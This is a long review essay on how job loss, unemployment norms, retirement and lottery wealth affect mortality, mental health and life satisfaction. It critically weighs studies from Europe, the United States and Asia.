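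To make the two groups alike, they estimated each man's probability of being at a closing plant from characteristics such as his health and work history. They then weighted each man in the comparison group by *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is that probability. A man with a 20% probability gets a weight of 0.25, and a man with a 2% probability gets about 0.02. The comparison group's average therefore depends mostly on the men who most resembled those who lost their jobs.

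| Period | Extra mortality among men whose plant closed |
|---|---|
| Year of closure | 84% |
| Years 1–4 | 36% |
| Years 1–10 | 17% |
| Years 1–20 | 10% |

The last three periods overlap, so early deaths count in all of them. If job loss had only hastened the deaths of men who would have died a few years later anyway, the excess should have disappeared over 20 years, but it didn't.

Deaths from circulatory disease rose, and so did suicides and suicide attempts, especially in the first three years. Alcohol-related disease, mental illness and traffic accidents also led to more deaths and hospital stays. Cancer did not increase, which suggests that job loss itself did the harm, because men who were simply less healthy or heavier smokers to begin with would probably have had more cancer too.

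Results from the United States are at least as bad. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched the earnings records of Pennsylvania workers from the 1970s and 1980s to death records up to 2006. Men who lost long-held jobs had mortality 50–100% higher than expected in the following year. Twenty years later, their annual risk of dying was still 10–15% higher. If that increase lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy.

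These percentages look large partly because few men of working age die in any given year, so the number of extra deaths is easier to interpret. *In Sickness and in Health* (2020), the Finnish research that VATT summarizes, found 27 extra deaths over five years for every 10,000 men who lost their jobs, and 115 over two decades. About 40% of these were deaths of the men's partners, who had not lost a job. *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality*, a Dutch study of firm closures, found a larger effect among older male workers, with 60 extra deaths per 10,000 over five years.

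Not every study agrees. In Sweden, Eliason and Storrie found higher mortality among men only in the first four years after a closure, according to Browning and Heinesen. An earlier Danish paper by Browning, Dano and Heinesen, *Job displacement and stress-related health outcomes* (2006), concluded "unequivocally" that losing a job did not cause hospital stays for stress-related disease. Browning and Heinesen's later study had much more data and looked only at closures and men with steady jobs. It found more deaths from circulatory disease, but still no increase in hospital stays for it. The rise in mortality soon after job loss therefore seems solid to me, but I'm less certain that it lasts 20 years.

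Studying closures deals with selection, but it doesn't separate the things that people lose with a job. A worker loses a wage, a routine, colleagues and a position in the town on the same day, and has to start looking for work. The Finnish earnings records show that the financial loss can be permanent. The data on the Finnish workers' partners help separate these losses. The partners lost household income and had to live with a distressed spouse, but they kept whatever jobs they had, so their extra deaths can't come from losing the latent functions of their own work.

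A closure study also measures the effect of losing a job, which is different from the effect of living without one. Many of these men found new work, sometimes in worse jobs. Browning and Heinesen found larger effects on mortality where local unemployment was high, perhaps because the men there stayed unemployed longer, or because the whole area was in decline. Browning and Heinesen, like Sullivan and von Wachter, studied men with long or steady careers, who probably had more to lose than most.

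### Pleasant days and dissatisfying lives

The outcomes so far have been distress, overall life satisfaction and death, but diaries of how people feel during the day give quite a different result.

Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2009), in *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day*, interviewed 366 full-time employees and 348 long-term unemployed people in Berlin and the Magdeburg region. Each person filled in a diary of the previous day, rating from 0 to 10 how strongly they had felt various emotions during each episode. The researchers calculated the net affect of each episode by subtracting the average rating of the negative emotions from that of the positive ones. They then averaged net affect over the day, giving longer episodes more weight.

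The unemployed were far less satisfied with their lives than the employed, at 4.6 out of 10 compared with 7.1. But the two groups had nearly the same net affect over the day, at 4.24 for the unemployed and 4.23 for the employed.

Two effects cancelled each other out. Unemployed people felt worse than employed people during nearly everything both groups did, including meals, television and time with friends. Knabe and colleagues call this the saddening effect. The second, the time-composition effect, came from how the two groups spent their days. Employed people spent an average of six hours a day at work, which had the lowest net affect of all their activities. The unemployed filled those hours with things they liked more. For example, they spent 1 hour 42 minutes a day socializing, compared with 53 minutes for the employed.

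In an invented example, a worker and an unemployed person are each awake for 16 hours. The unemployed person enjoys chores and leisure one point less than the worker does, and also has to look for a job, which is less enjoyable than working.

| Activity | Worker's hours | Worker's rating | Unemployed person's hours | Unemployed person's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 8 | 3 | 0 | – |
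| Job search | 0 | – | 2 | 1 |
| Chores | 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Leisure and friends | 4 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| **Average over the day** | | **4.25** | | **4.25** |

If the unemployed person's lower ratings applied to the worker's timetable, with work still rated 3, the average would fall by half a point to 3.75. This fall is the saddening effect. Switching to the unemployed person's timetable then adds half a point back. In the German data, the two effects were −0.45 and +0.46. In the example, the worker would also be happier than the unemployed person on a Sunday, when neither works, as Knabe and colleagues found.

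The exact tie depends on the measure. Knabe and colleagues also measured how satisfied people were during each episode and the share of the day in which their strongest feeling was negative. On both measures, unemployed people's more enjoyable mix of activities offset only about a quarter of the saddening effect. The remaining gaps were small and not statistically significant, but a sample of 714 people may be too small to detect a modest difference.

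The two groups also differed greatly in income and education. Average household income was €888 a month among the unemployed and €2,974 among the employed, and 14% of the unemployed had a degree, compared with 55% of the employed. Poverty and selection probably explain some of the large gap in life satisfaction. But they should have made the unemployed people's days worse too, so it is more surprising that their days were about as good as those of the employed.

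Hoang and Knabe (2021), in *Time use, unemployment, and well-being*, used a nationally representative British survey from 2014–15 and found that unemployed people were much less satisfied with life than workers and enjoyed most activities less. Workers, however, rated work among their least enjoyable activities. In an account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers conclude that most unemployed people seem able to enjoy their days but suffer when someone asks them to reflect on their lives.

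Knabe and colleagues think that people get used to unemployment day to day but still believe that a good life includes a job. People compare themselves with that ideal when asked about their life as a whole, but not when asked about yesterday's lunch. If so, much of the dissatisfaction depends on what people think they ought to be doing, and that belief could change if hardly anyone had a job.

The saddening effect is harder to predict, because nobody knows how much of it comes from being poor and insecure. If a secure income removed even half of it, people without jobs might have better days than workers do now. They also wouldn't have to look for work, which the unemployed Germans rated as the worst part of their day.

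## Comparisons in which joblessness stays the same and its social meaning changes

If unemployed people rate their lives poorly because they think a good life includes a job, their life satisfaction should rise when that expectation goes away, even if they still have no job and spend their days as before. If the cause is instead that they have too little to do, or nobody to do it with, being reclassified as retired shouldn't help. Pension rules make it possible to test this, because they can turn a jobless person of 60 into a retiree from one month to the next.

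### Retiring from unemployment

Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, built their test on a theory by the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton. In this theory, wellbeing has two parts. One depends on what people consume and how much leisure they have. The other, called identity utility (*I*), depends on how well they live up to the norms for their social category. People of working age are supposed to have a job and people of retirement age are not, so

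*I*(working age, no job) < *I*(working age, job) = *I*(retirement age, no job).

Retiring should raise the wellbeing of an unemployed person, who moves from the first term to the last, and leave a worker's about the same, because the terms for work and retirement are equal.

The data came from 26 annual rounds of a German household survey. The main group was 696 people who had been unemployed for at least the two years before they retired. On retirement, their average life satisfaction rose from 6.12 to 6.47 out of 10, and stayed near that level in the following years. Among some 2,100 people who retired from a job, average life satisfaction stayed at about 7.2. Hetschko and colleagues interpret the gain in the same way in the final version, published in 2014.

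A rise of 0.35 points is about 0.17 standard deviations. By comparison, getting married adds about 0.2 points, according to VoxEU's *How retiring makes unemployed happier*, a summary by the researchers. When the long-term unemployed retired, 43% became more satisfied and 27% became less so. Men accounted for most of the clear gains. After adjustment for health, income and family changes, men who retired from their first long spell of unemployment gained 0.41 points more than men who retired from a job. For women in the same position the difference was only 0.03, although women who had also been unemployed earlier in life did gain.

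Hetschko and colleagues conclude that failing to meet the norm of working is "solely responsible" for the lasting harm of unemployment, and that missing structure, activity and contact matter little in the long run. Their main evidence is that people recovered fully once they retired. Of the long-term unemployed, 258 were still employed three years before retiring. On average, they rated their lives 6.31 in that job, 6.25 while unemployed and 6.61 after retiring.

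However, unemployment had barely lowered these people's average life satisfaction, which was almost a point below that of other workers even while they had jobs. Among men over 50, a spell of unemployment just before retirement lowered life satisfaction by 0.29 points, compared with 0.64 for other spells. Perhaps a jobless man of 59 already thinks of himself as half retired. Someone who loses a job at 35 has more satisfaction to lose, and we can't assume that a change of label would restore all of it.

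### Job search, money and routine

Retirement also ends the duty to look for work, and this relief seems to matter a lot. VoxEU reports a gain of about 0.3 points for a typical man who had not been looking for a job and nearly 0.7 for one who had. The extra gain is imprecisely estimated, but the 0.3 points can't come from giving up job search, since these men weren't searching. Between 1986 and 2008, Germany let many unemployed people over 58 draw benefits without having to accept job offers.

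Money is harder to rule out. The incomes of the long-term unemployed rose by about 6% when they retired, and Hetschko and colleagues adjusted for this but not for how secure the income was. A pension lasts for life, while an unemployment benefit may run out or depend on a means test, so Fryer would expect people to feel better after the switch even if the amount stayed the same. A small 1987 study by Frese and Mohr fits his view. Of the 46 unemployed blue-collar workers they questioned, those who were still unemployed two years later had become more depressed and more worried about money, while those who had retired had fewer problems of both kinds.

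Hetschko and colleagues also assume that daily routines stay the same, without measuring them. Someone who has avoided the neighbours for three years may start accepting invitations once they can say "I'm retired" instead of "I'm looking". The norm would still be the original cause, but part of the gain would come through company and activity, two of Jahoda's latent functions.

People might also gain because they choose to retire, but choosing the date doesn't seem to be necessary. Many participants had little say over the timing, because people on means-tested benefits had to claim a pension as soon as they qualified. In further checks, Hetschko and colleagues found an even larger gain among people whose retirement was determined by outside circumstances. Accepting retirement may still be necessary, because the study included only people who said they didn't intend to return to work. Its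 findings don't cover those who retired reluctantly and still wanted a job.

### When other people retire

A European study avoids some of these problems by looking at men who stayed unemployed and did not draw a pension. Most countries have an early retirement age, when people can first claim a public pension, usually at a reduced rate. When a man passes it, others his age begin to retire, and not working becomes more normal. In *Why life gets better after age 50, for some*, van de Kraats, Galama and colleagues (2022) used differences in this age, which ranged from 56 to 64 across ten countries and different birth years. They could compare, for example, the change in unemployed Frenchmen's mental health after 56 with the change at the same ages among unemployed Swiss men, who had to wait until 63.

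The researchers counted a man as depressed if he reported at least 4 of 12 symptoms, such as poor sleep, tearfulness or having no hopes for the future. After unemployed men passed the early retirement age, the share with depression fell by 15 percentage points compared with all men who had not yet reached theirs. It fell by 23 points when the comparison included only men whose early retirement age was 63 or 64. The researchers could also use the second comparison to check whether the groups had already been diverging, and they found no sign of this for depression. More of the unemployed men also began to describe themselves as retired, although they had no pension.

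Other groups did not improve. Men with jobs already met the norm, disabled men were largely exempt from it, and women in these generations faced a weaker expectation to work. Van de Kraats and colleagues also tested three other explanations: more generous benefits, the approach of a secure pension, and having more retired friends to spend time with. They found no support for any of them.

The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Four to five years after the early retirement age, the estimated fall in depression reaches 37 percentage points, but only 27% of the unemployed men in the sample were depressed. So the estimate makes sense only if depression would otherwise have become much more common. The share of all men who were retired rose by only 10 to 12 percentage points on average, which seems a small change in the social climate for such a large effect. The analysis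 also uses about 3,000 observations and only nine different retirement ages, so the true margin of error is probably wider than reported.

Once an unemployed man reaches the early retirement age, he can also often claim a pension if things get bad, instead of depending on finding an employer. This may be a comfort even if he never claims it. Unemployed women had the same option and did not improve, which counts against this explanation. But the study classified people by income and hours, not by whether they were looking for work, so many of the "unemployed" women may have been homemakers who were content to be at home.

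Chan and colleagues add that both studies took place in Europe. In countries with weaker safety nets, such as the United States, losing housing or health insurance may harm unemployed people more than losing an identity does.

### Unemployed people among other unemployed people

Retirement removes the norm for one age group. The norm might also weaken for everyone where many people have no job. Clark (2001) tested this in *Unemployment As A Social Norm*, using seven annual rounds of a British household survey and a 12-item mental health questionnaire. Unemployed people had better mental health if their partner, other members of their household or more people in their region were unemployed too. The effect was much stronger for men. For people with jobs, other people's unemployment often had the opposite effect, probably because it made them worry about losing their own jobs.

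Clark also found that people whose wellbeing fell most when they became unemployed were somewhat more likely to look for work and less likely to stay unemployed. If unemployment hurts less where it is common, people there may have less reason to find work, and a temporary rise in unemployment could become a lasting one.

In Germany, the difference in life satisfaction between employed and unemployed men was also smaller in states with more unemployment, as Clark, Knabe and Rätzel (2008), in *Unemployment as a social norm in Germany*, found. Their simple trend line is

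gap = 1.92 − 0.03 × unemployment rate (in %),

so the gap is about 1.8 points at 5% unemployment and 1.3 points at 20%. Even at 20%, most of the gap remains. It also narrows partly for an unwelcome reason, which is that men with jobs are less satisfied where unemployment is high. In one of the two main analyses, unemployed men were worse off in such places too, just by less than employed men. The difference between the two groups was significant only at the 10% level. Among women there was no such pattern.

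Researchers disagree about whether the effect exists. According to an abstract quoted on the blog Bakadesuyo, Oesch and Lipps analysed the same German survey and a Swiss one, and found that becoming unemployed hurt as much where regional unemployment was high as where it was low. But *The externality cost of neighbour's at work* (2016) compared neighbourhoods instead of regions and found that unemployment hurt much less where the local rate was high. People probably compare themselves with their neighbours more than with strangers elsewhere in the same German state, so the effect may be easier to detect in smaller areas.

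High local unemployment is an imperfect measure of the norm that adults should work. It makes finding a job harder, which should make unemployed people feel worse and hide some of the norm's effect. But it also gives them more company during the day and lets them blame the economy rather than themselves, and either could help even if the norm stayed the same. The benefit of high local unemployment doesn't seem to extend to physical health, since job loss increased mortality more in Danish areas with high unemployment.

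Some researchers have tried to measure the norm to work more directly. In Switzerland, Stutzer and Lalive used regional support for cutting unemployment benefits in a referendum as a sign of a strong work ethic. Hetschko and colleagues report that the study found a smaller gap in wellbeing between employed and unemployed people where the work ethic was weaker. According to Chan and colleagues, a meta-analysis by Gedikli and colleagues found that unemployment was linked to greater harm in countries where the norm to work was stronger. These comparisons are suggestive, but places with a strong work ethic may differ in other ways. For example, voters who want to cut benefits may also treat unemployed neighbours less kindly, or live where jobs are easier to find.

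### Furloughed workers and mothers at home

Furlough during the Covid-19 pandemic was almost the reverse of retiring from unemployment. Under schemes such as Britain's, people stopped working but kept their employer, job title and most of their pay. Jahoda's theory predicts that they would suffer, because they lost their timetable, tasks and daily contact with colleagues. If most of the harm of unemployment comes from breaking the norm that people should work, furloughed people should have felt much as workers did, since nobody blamed them for staying at home.

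The pandemic makes this a poor test, though. Lockdowns also took structure and company away from people who were still working, and those who had to leave home to work risked infection. Many furloughed workers expected to return within months, while others feared losing their jobs. Even if furloughed and working people had felt equally well in 2020, this wouldn't show that people can do without the latent functions of work for years.

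Mothers at home are a more lasting example of people without a job whom others may not expect to have one. Chan and colleagues report that Ciciolla and colleagues (2017) found that mothers' wellbeing depended most on whether their employment status matched what they wanted. Mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job fared worst, even compared with mothers who would have preferred to be at home but worked mainly because they needed the money.

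Being without a paid job can suit some mothers and make others miserable. This is a problem for the view that everyone needs what a job provides, but it doesn't show that social norms explain the difference. A mother may want a job because she misses adult company, as Jahoda would expect. The unhappiness may also come before the wish for a job, since a mother who is already miserable at home has good reason to want to be somewhere else.

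### Sage's case against the work ethic

In *We must challenge the centrality of paid work in our lives*, the social policy researcher Daniel Sage (2018) argues that people with jobs are more satisfied because their societies treat employment as the main source of identity and respect, not because people have an innate need for it. He points to evidence that unemployed people feel better once they retire and that unemployed women suffer more in countries where most women have jobs. Paid work also ranks among the least pleasant things people do in smartphone surveys. In his own analysis of a European survey, unemployed people with a weaker work ethic tended to have higher wellbeing.

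Job guarantees and compulsory programmes for the unemployed may help the people who take part, but Sage thinks they also reinforce the belief that makes joblessness shameful. Van de Kraats and colleagues describe the same trade-off for job-search and training requirements, which may hurt those who still can't find work. Sage would rather blur the line between working and not working, through a basic income, longer parental leave, shorter hours and paid sabbaticals.

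Those who think the needs are universal can reply that status is one of Jahoda's five functions, so her theory also predicts that people will feel better when they become respectable retirees. The German result suggests that status matters a great deal, but not that the other four functions are unimportant. The unpleasantness of work is also a weak objection, because Jahoda thought that people benefit from a timetable they wouldn't have chosen. And the causation in Sage's survey result could be reversed, if people who cope well with unemployment come to care less about work.

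A more troubling reply is that life satisfaction can rise because people expect less. Hetschko and colleagues themselves think unemployed people recover when they give up hope of a job. Those people might be more at peace without living any better. The European study is some evidence against this reply, because its questionnaire covers sleep, appetite, concentration and enjoyment as well as hopes, and people don't usually sleep better just by lowering their standards.

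Marienthal is also a problem for Sage. Joblessness was normal there, yet most families became resigned. He could answer that they were desperately poor, and that the rest of Austria still expected them to work.

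## Retirement

Retirement is the largest existing case of life without work, and most retirees say they are content. Chen and Wettstein (2025), in *A Review of Existing Measures of Retirement Well-Being*, report that 92% of retired US households are "very" or "moderately" satisfied. The only other answer was "not at all", so a retiree with mixed feelings counts as satisfied. The share who were "very satisfied" with retirement fell from 60.5% in 1998 to 48.6% in 2012, according to Senior Voice Alaska's *Fewer retirees report having a great time* (2016). The fall was not limited to one income group, and the researcher who found it couldn't explain it. But in most surveys, Americans over 60, some of whom still work, rate their lives between 7 and 8 out of 10.

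### How wellbeing changes when people retire

Wang's *Profiling retirees in the retirement transition and adjustment process* (2007) looked for typical patterns in two samples of about 1,000 US retirees each. It used growth mixture modelling, which treats a sample as a mix of hidden groups and estimates each group's curve over time and who belongs to it. It found three patterns, none of which was a lasting decline. According to Chan and colleagues, about 70% of retirees changed little, about 25% had a dip followed by a recovery, and about 5% improved, often after leaving stressful or unhappy circumstances.

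One reason may be that the samples included only people who lived for at least about eight years after retiring. Suppose 100 people retire and ten of them become steadily more miserable. If six of those ten die within eight years, only four remain in the sample, probably too few for the model to identify as a group.

Other studies found a group that got worse. *Well-being trajectories and dynamic resource shifts in the transitions of retirement* found that 25% of participants in Taiwan started with low wellbeing and declined over three interviews, while the rest started high and rose slightly. *Retirement and life satisfaction among middle-aged and older adults* also found a declining group, whose members tended to have higher incomes but less social support than those who became more satisfied. In *Changes of Life Satisfaction in the Transition to Retirement*, Pinquart and Schindler (2007)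 found three groups among 1,456 German retirees, including one whose satisfaction rose sharply at retirement and then gradually declined.

Some of this disagreement comes from the method. The Taiwanese model allowed only straight lines, so it couldn't have shown a dip and recovery. Wang's percentages are therefore a rough description of one country's surviving retirees, and we can't use them to estimate how many people would cope elsewhere.

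### Forced and voluntary retirement

According to Chan and colleagues, 20% to 30% of retirees feel they were forced to stop working, usually by illness, a layoff or the need to care for someone. *Predictors of Retirement Voluntariness Using Canadian Longitudinal Study on Aging Data* (MacLean, Wolfson and colleagues, 2024) found a similar share, 28%, among recent Canadian retirees. Forced retirees consistently report worse mental and physical health than voluntary ones, but a Swedish study suggests that much of this difference doesn't come from retiring.

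*Retirement as risk or relief?* (Hansson, Berg and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 5,913 Swedes in their sixties every year from 2015 to 2023. It measured retirement on a four-level scale, from not retired to fully retired. Life satisfaction rose by 0.04 standard deviations with each step up the scale, or about 0.12 for someone who retired completely. Depressive symptoms fell by a similar amount.

Participants also said whether they had chosen when to retire freely, partly or not at all. With each step away from free choice, average life satisfaction over the whole study was 0.44 lower, and the total gain in life satisfaction was about 0.12 smaller. So only a small part of the gap in satisfaction between people with more and less choice opened up as they retired.

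*Involuntary Retirement and Depression Among Adults*, a meta-analysis of longitudinal studies, found that people who retired involuntarily had a 31% higher risk of depression than people with jobs. But depression also raised the risk of involuntary retirement by 70%.

Forced retirement did seem to do harm at older ages. Among Swedes who retired at 69, depressive symptoms rose if they had no choice or had been very satisfied with their jobs. At 61, even forced retirement may bring relief, because many people who leave that early are ill or worn out. People still working at 69 are more likely to enjoy their jobs.

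Being forced to keep working is about as bad for health as being forced to retire, according to a review by Bassanini and Caroli cited in Filomena and Picchio's *Retirement and health outcomes in a meta-analytical framework* (2022). This resembles the finding that mothers do worst when their employment status doesn't match what they want.

### Pension ages as natural experiments

Comparing retirees with workers is misleading because poor health makes people retire. Researchers can avoid this problem by using pension ages, since many people retire as soon as they qualify for a pension, but their health shouldn't change suddenly at that age for other reasons.

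Suppose that 40% of people just below the pension age are retired, and 60% of people just above it. The younger group has an average of 2.50 depressive symptoms and the older group 2.45. If the extra retirements caused the whole difference, then

effect of retiring = (2.45 − 2.50) / (0.60 − 0.40) = −0.25 symptoms.

Only a fifth of the people retired because they reached the pension age, so the small difference between the groups implies a larger effect on that fifth. The result doesn't cover people who would have stopped working earlier anyway, and it is weak evidence about someone who stops at 40.

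The method also assumes that reaching the pension age affects health only by making people retire. This assumption can fail. In the European study of unemployed men, their mental health improved once they passed the early retirement age, although they drew no pension. Men with jobs showed no such improvement, which is reassuring because most pension-age studies start with workers.

Retirement seems to help mental health a little. *Retirement timing, living arrangements and mental health* (Maddock, Simmons and colleagues, 2026) followed 10,698 workers in 20 countries as they retired. Using the pension age as a natural experiment, it estimated that retiring removed an average of 0.26 symptoms on a 12-symptom scale, or about one symptom for every four retirees. In a separate analysis of the same people, symptoms fell slightly for two years after retirement, then began to rise. This analysis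 adjusted for age and the number of chronic illnesses, but the later rise could still reflect bereavement or worsening health. People who lived alone had more symptoms throughout, but retiring affected them no differently.

Filomena and Picchio collected 308 estimates of how retirement affects health, from 85 articles. Most showed no significant effect:

| Outcome | Health got worse | No significant effect | Health improved |
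|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 12 | 60 | 33 |
| Self-rated general health | 5 | 17 | 24 |
| Physical health | 10 | 47 | 14 |
| Use of health care | 1 | 30 | 13 |
| Mortality | 8 | 32 | 2 |

They conclude that the average effect is positive but extremely small, and that involuntary or mandatory retirement does slight harm. Their measure probably understates the effects, though. It is a partial correlation, roughly

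*r* = *t* / √*n*,

where *n* is the sample size and *t* is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. Pension-age studies have large standard errors, so even a big effect gets a low score. For example, Sato, Noguchi and Inoue (2025), in *Heterogeneity in the association between retirement and cognitive function*, estimated that retirement improved memory by 0.42 standard deviations in a sample of 7,432. On Filomena and Picchio's measure that is only about 0.03, less than half of what they would call a small effect.

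The evidence on physical health is contradictory. *The impact of retirement on blood pressure* found that retirement raised men's blood pressure in China. *Hypothesis test of specific parametric structure in a generalized additive model* reports that it accelerated biological ageing by about 0.87 years in a British study. In Italy, however, working longer seemed to harm men's health. Ardito, Leombruni and colleagues (2020), in *To Work or Not to Work?*, used the fact that men born early in the year tended to retire at an older age, and found that a higher pension age led to more hospital stays for cardiovascular disease. Their sample of 94,521 men makes chance an unlikely explanation. The effect of retirement may depend on what the job was like and what people do after leaving it.

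Few estimates show that retirement lowers mortality, and selection may explain many of those that show it raises mortality. A meta-analysis by Sewdas and colleagues, which Filomena and Picchio describe, found that people who retired early were no more likely to die than people who kept working. Those who retired at the normal age had higher mortality, but people who keep working past that age tend to be unusually healthy. There is no sign of a jump in deaths like the one among Danish men in the year their plant closed.

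### Memory and reasoning

Many people worry that the mind declines without work to exercise it. In *Mental Retirement* (2010), the economists Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis tested this by comparing countries whose pension policies encourage people to retire at different ages. According to Chan and colleagues, Rohwedder and Willis found that early retirement caused significant drops in cognitive ability, and later studies confirmed this within the US and the UK. Chan and colleagues now consider the causal link "established".

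Comparisons between countries are not enough to show that retirement harms memory, because countries with low pension ages may differ in other ways. For instance, if fewer of their 60-year-olds finished secondary school, that group might do worse on memory tests even if none of them had retired. Comparisons within a country avoid this problem, but their results conflict. Sato and colleagues list studies that used the same few surveys and found harm, no effect or a benefit. They also cite a review that repeated earlier analyses and found that the results depended heavily on the choice of statistical method.

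Sato and colleagues compared the memory of workers and retirees in 19 countries. Participants heard ten words and tried to recall them immediately and again five minutes later, for a maximum score of 20. Workers averaged 11.1, and people who had retired at least two years earlier averaged 10.8. The gap disappeared after adjustment for earlier memory scores, health and other differences. But when Sato and colleagues used pension ages as a natural experiment, they estimated that retirees recalled 1.35 more words than they would have had they kept working, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 2.4. The benefit was larger for women, people with more education and money, and people who were already healthy and physically active.

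Sato and colleagues think that the ordinary comparison hides the benefit because people in poor health retire earlier. This is possible, but the resulting bias would have to exceed one word on the memory test, even after adjustment for baseline memory and dozens of other characteristics. Their natural experiment also relies partly on differences between countries, so it shares a weakness with Rohwedder and Willis's study. And if minds decline slowly from lack of use, a test a few years after retirement may come too soon to detect the decline.

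In Hansson and colleagues' Swedish data, memory and reasoning improved among people who retired at 61 and declined among those who retired at 69. Practice with the tests may explain part of this difference. Average scores on both tests rose over the study even though everyone was getting older, presumably because people got used to the tests. Those who retired at 61 did so near the start of the study, when practice would have helped most. Overall, it isn't clear whether retirement harms or helps cognition.

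### Purpose

Meta-analyses have found that retirees have slightly less eudaimonic wellbeing than workers, including a weaker sense of purpose. But Yemiscigil and colleagues (2021), as reported by Chan and colleagues, found that people of lower socioeconomic status, or in physically demanding jobs with little autonomy, often gained a sense of purpose when they retired.

This fits poorly with Jahoda's view that people could find some collective purpose in practically any job. A warehouse packer might find more purpose in looking after a grandchild or running a club than in packing boxes, while a surgeon who retires has more purpose to lose. Hansson and colleagues found a similar pattern in life satisfaction, which rose more among people who had disliked their jobs.

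### Why most retirees are content

Retirees lack the latent functions of work almost as much as unemployed people do, with an overall gap of *d* = 0.70 between retirees and workers. They have less social contact than unemployed people (a difference of 0.24). On Jahoda's theory, retirees should therefore have low wellbeing.

The puzzle shrinks once we consider which functions they lack. Multiplying each significant gap by its weight in predicting mental health, as before, gives

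(1.05 × 0.05) + (0.97 × 0.03) + (0.56 × 0.16) + (0.16 × 0.13) ≈ 0.19

for contact, activity, purpose and status respectively. The same calculation gives 0.46 for the unemployed, mostly because they also lack money, status and time structure. So even if the weights are causal, retirees should be only slightly worse off than workers. That still leaves the question of why most of them don't seem to be worse off at all.

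Money is part of the answer. Retirees report much less financial strain than unemployed people (Paul and colleagues found a difference of 0.83). Yet Chen and Wettstein found that income and wealth barely predict how satisfied older Americans are. Both findings could be true if security matters more than the amount of money. Even a modest lifetime pension lets people plan, as Fryer's theory requires. Credit card and other non-mortgage debt, which makes planning harder, was the only financial measure that Chen and Wettstein found to predict life satisfaction, and only in one survey.

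Status is probably at least as important. Retirees feel far more valued than unemployed people (0.72), and the long-term unemployed become more satisfied when they reach pension age, though they still have no job. Hansson and colleagues compared the moments when people first drew a pension, began to think of themselves as retirees, and stopped working. The change in how people saw themselves best fitted the data on wellbeing, although all three gave broadly similar results.

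The evidence that choice matters in retirement is weaker than it looks, because people who are forced out tend to be less satisfied anyway. But the pension-age studies are consistent with choice mattering, since a pension gives people the option of leaving, and those who leave probably expect to be better off.

Hansson and colleagues found, after adjusting for age, that retirees were slightly more satisfied than workers, so age alone can't explain retirees' contentment. Age may still make it easier to stop working. At 66, many of a person's friends are retiring too, and few people ask a new retiree what they plan to do next.

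### Volunteering and hobbies

The remaining explanation is that retirees find substitutes for work. Older people who volunteer tend to have higher life satisfaction, more purpose and better health, especially if they feel appreciated. Hobbies, clubs and exercise are also linked to less depression. The results for caring for others are more mixed. Grandparents who babysit occasionally tend to have better mental health, while those who become a child's main carer are often under strain.

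Chan and colleagues report that the benefits of volunteering appear at one hour a week, with little to gain beyond two. If volunteering causes these benefits, replacing what a job provides might be surprisingly easy. But most of the evidence is observational, and healthy, sociable people are more likely to volunteer in the first place. The low threshold is another reason for doubt, because if people who volunteer for one hour a week do about as well as those who volunteer for ten, volunteering may simply be a sign that they were already doing well.

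A randomized trial could settle this by asking some retirees to volunteer and others not to. Chan and colleagues cite a paper that draws on such a trial (Jongenelis and colleagues, 2022), but its title refers to "longitudinal associations", so it may compare people who actually volunteered with those who didn't, rather than the randomly assigned groups. If so, the selection problem remains. The claim about one or two hours therefore has no clear support from a trial.

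Substitutes for work, such as volunteering and hobbies, also can't be the main reason retirees are content. If they had replaced what work provided, retirees wouldn't report so much less activity and social contact than workers do. Most retirees seem to manage with less of both.

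## Lottery winners, and what workers say they would do

Retirees stop working late in life, usually after years of preparation. A lottery winner can be 30, and the amount they win depends on chance. Researchers can therefore use lotteries to study how wealth affects people of working age, and how many of them keep a job when they need it less.

When two people hold the same number of tickets in the same lottery draw, only chance determines which of them wins $500,000. Researchers who know how many tickets everyone held can compare such people almost as they would in a randomized trial of wealth. They need the ticket counts because people who buy more tickets win more often.

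### Wellbeing after a win

In the most famous lottery study, from 1978, the psychologist Philip Brickman and his colleagues compared 22 big winners of the Illinois State Lottery with 22 people from the same areas whom they found through the phone book. The winners were not significantly happier, and the study became a standard example of how people get used to good fortune.

The study had so few people that it could easily have missed a real effect. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, put the study's average prize at about $1.2 million in 2011 dollars and recalculated its margin of error. By their figures, the true effect of winning could have been anything from about 0.4 standard deviations less happiness to 0.7 more.

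Lindqvist and his co-authors had much better data, from three Swedish lotteries. One is a monthly subscription lottery that raises money for the Social Democratic Party. The researchers matched each big winner with four players of the same sex and age who had held the same number of tickets in that draw but had not won a large prize. The other two lotteries are part of a scratchcard game that sends some winners to a television show, where a new draw decides how much they get. For these, the researchers compared people who had won different amounts in the same year under the same rules.

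In 2016, Statistics Sweden sent these players a questionnaire, 5 to 22 years after their draws. The invitation didn't mention lotteries, so winners had no reason to think they should sound happy or unhappy about their prize. The researchers received 3,362 responses (69%) from people who had won a total of $277 million after tax. They had published their analysis plan before seeing the answers, so they couldn't pick the method that gave the most interesting result.

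| Outcome | Effect of winning $100,000 (*d*) | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with finances | 0.067 | 0.043 to 0.091 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.037 | 0.010 to 0.064 |
| Happiness | 0.016 | −0.011 to 0.043 |
| Mental health | 0.013 | −0.018 to 0.044 |

An effect of 0.037 is about 0.07 points on the 0–10 scale of life satisfaction. At that rate, a winner would need a prize of roughly $490,000 to match the 0.35 points that long-term unemployed Germans gained when they retired. The comparison is crude because the two studies differ in country and method, but it suggests that a more respectable status can be worth a lot of money.

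The gain in life satisfaction seems to last, with no sign of fading even among people who had won at least 11 years earlier. The popular lesson of the 1978 study therefore looks wrong for life satisfaction, though it may be closer to the truth for happiness. The rescaled estimate from the Illinois winners was 0.014, almost the same as the Swedish one.

Most of the improvement in life satisfaction seems to come from winners being more satisfied with their finances. When Lindqvist and colleagues held financial satisfaction constant, the effect of a prize on life satisfaction shrank by 73%. Winners may also have been somewhat more satisfied with their spare time, but this result was not quite statistically significant.

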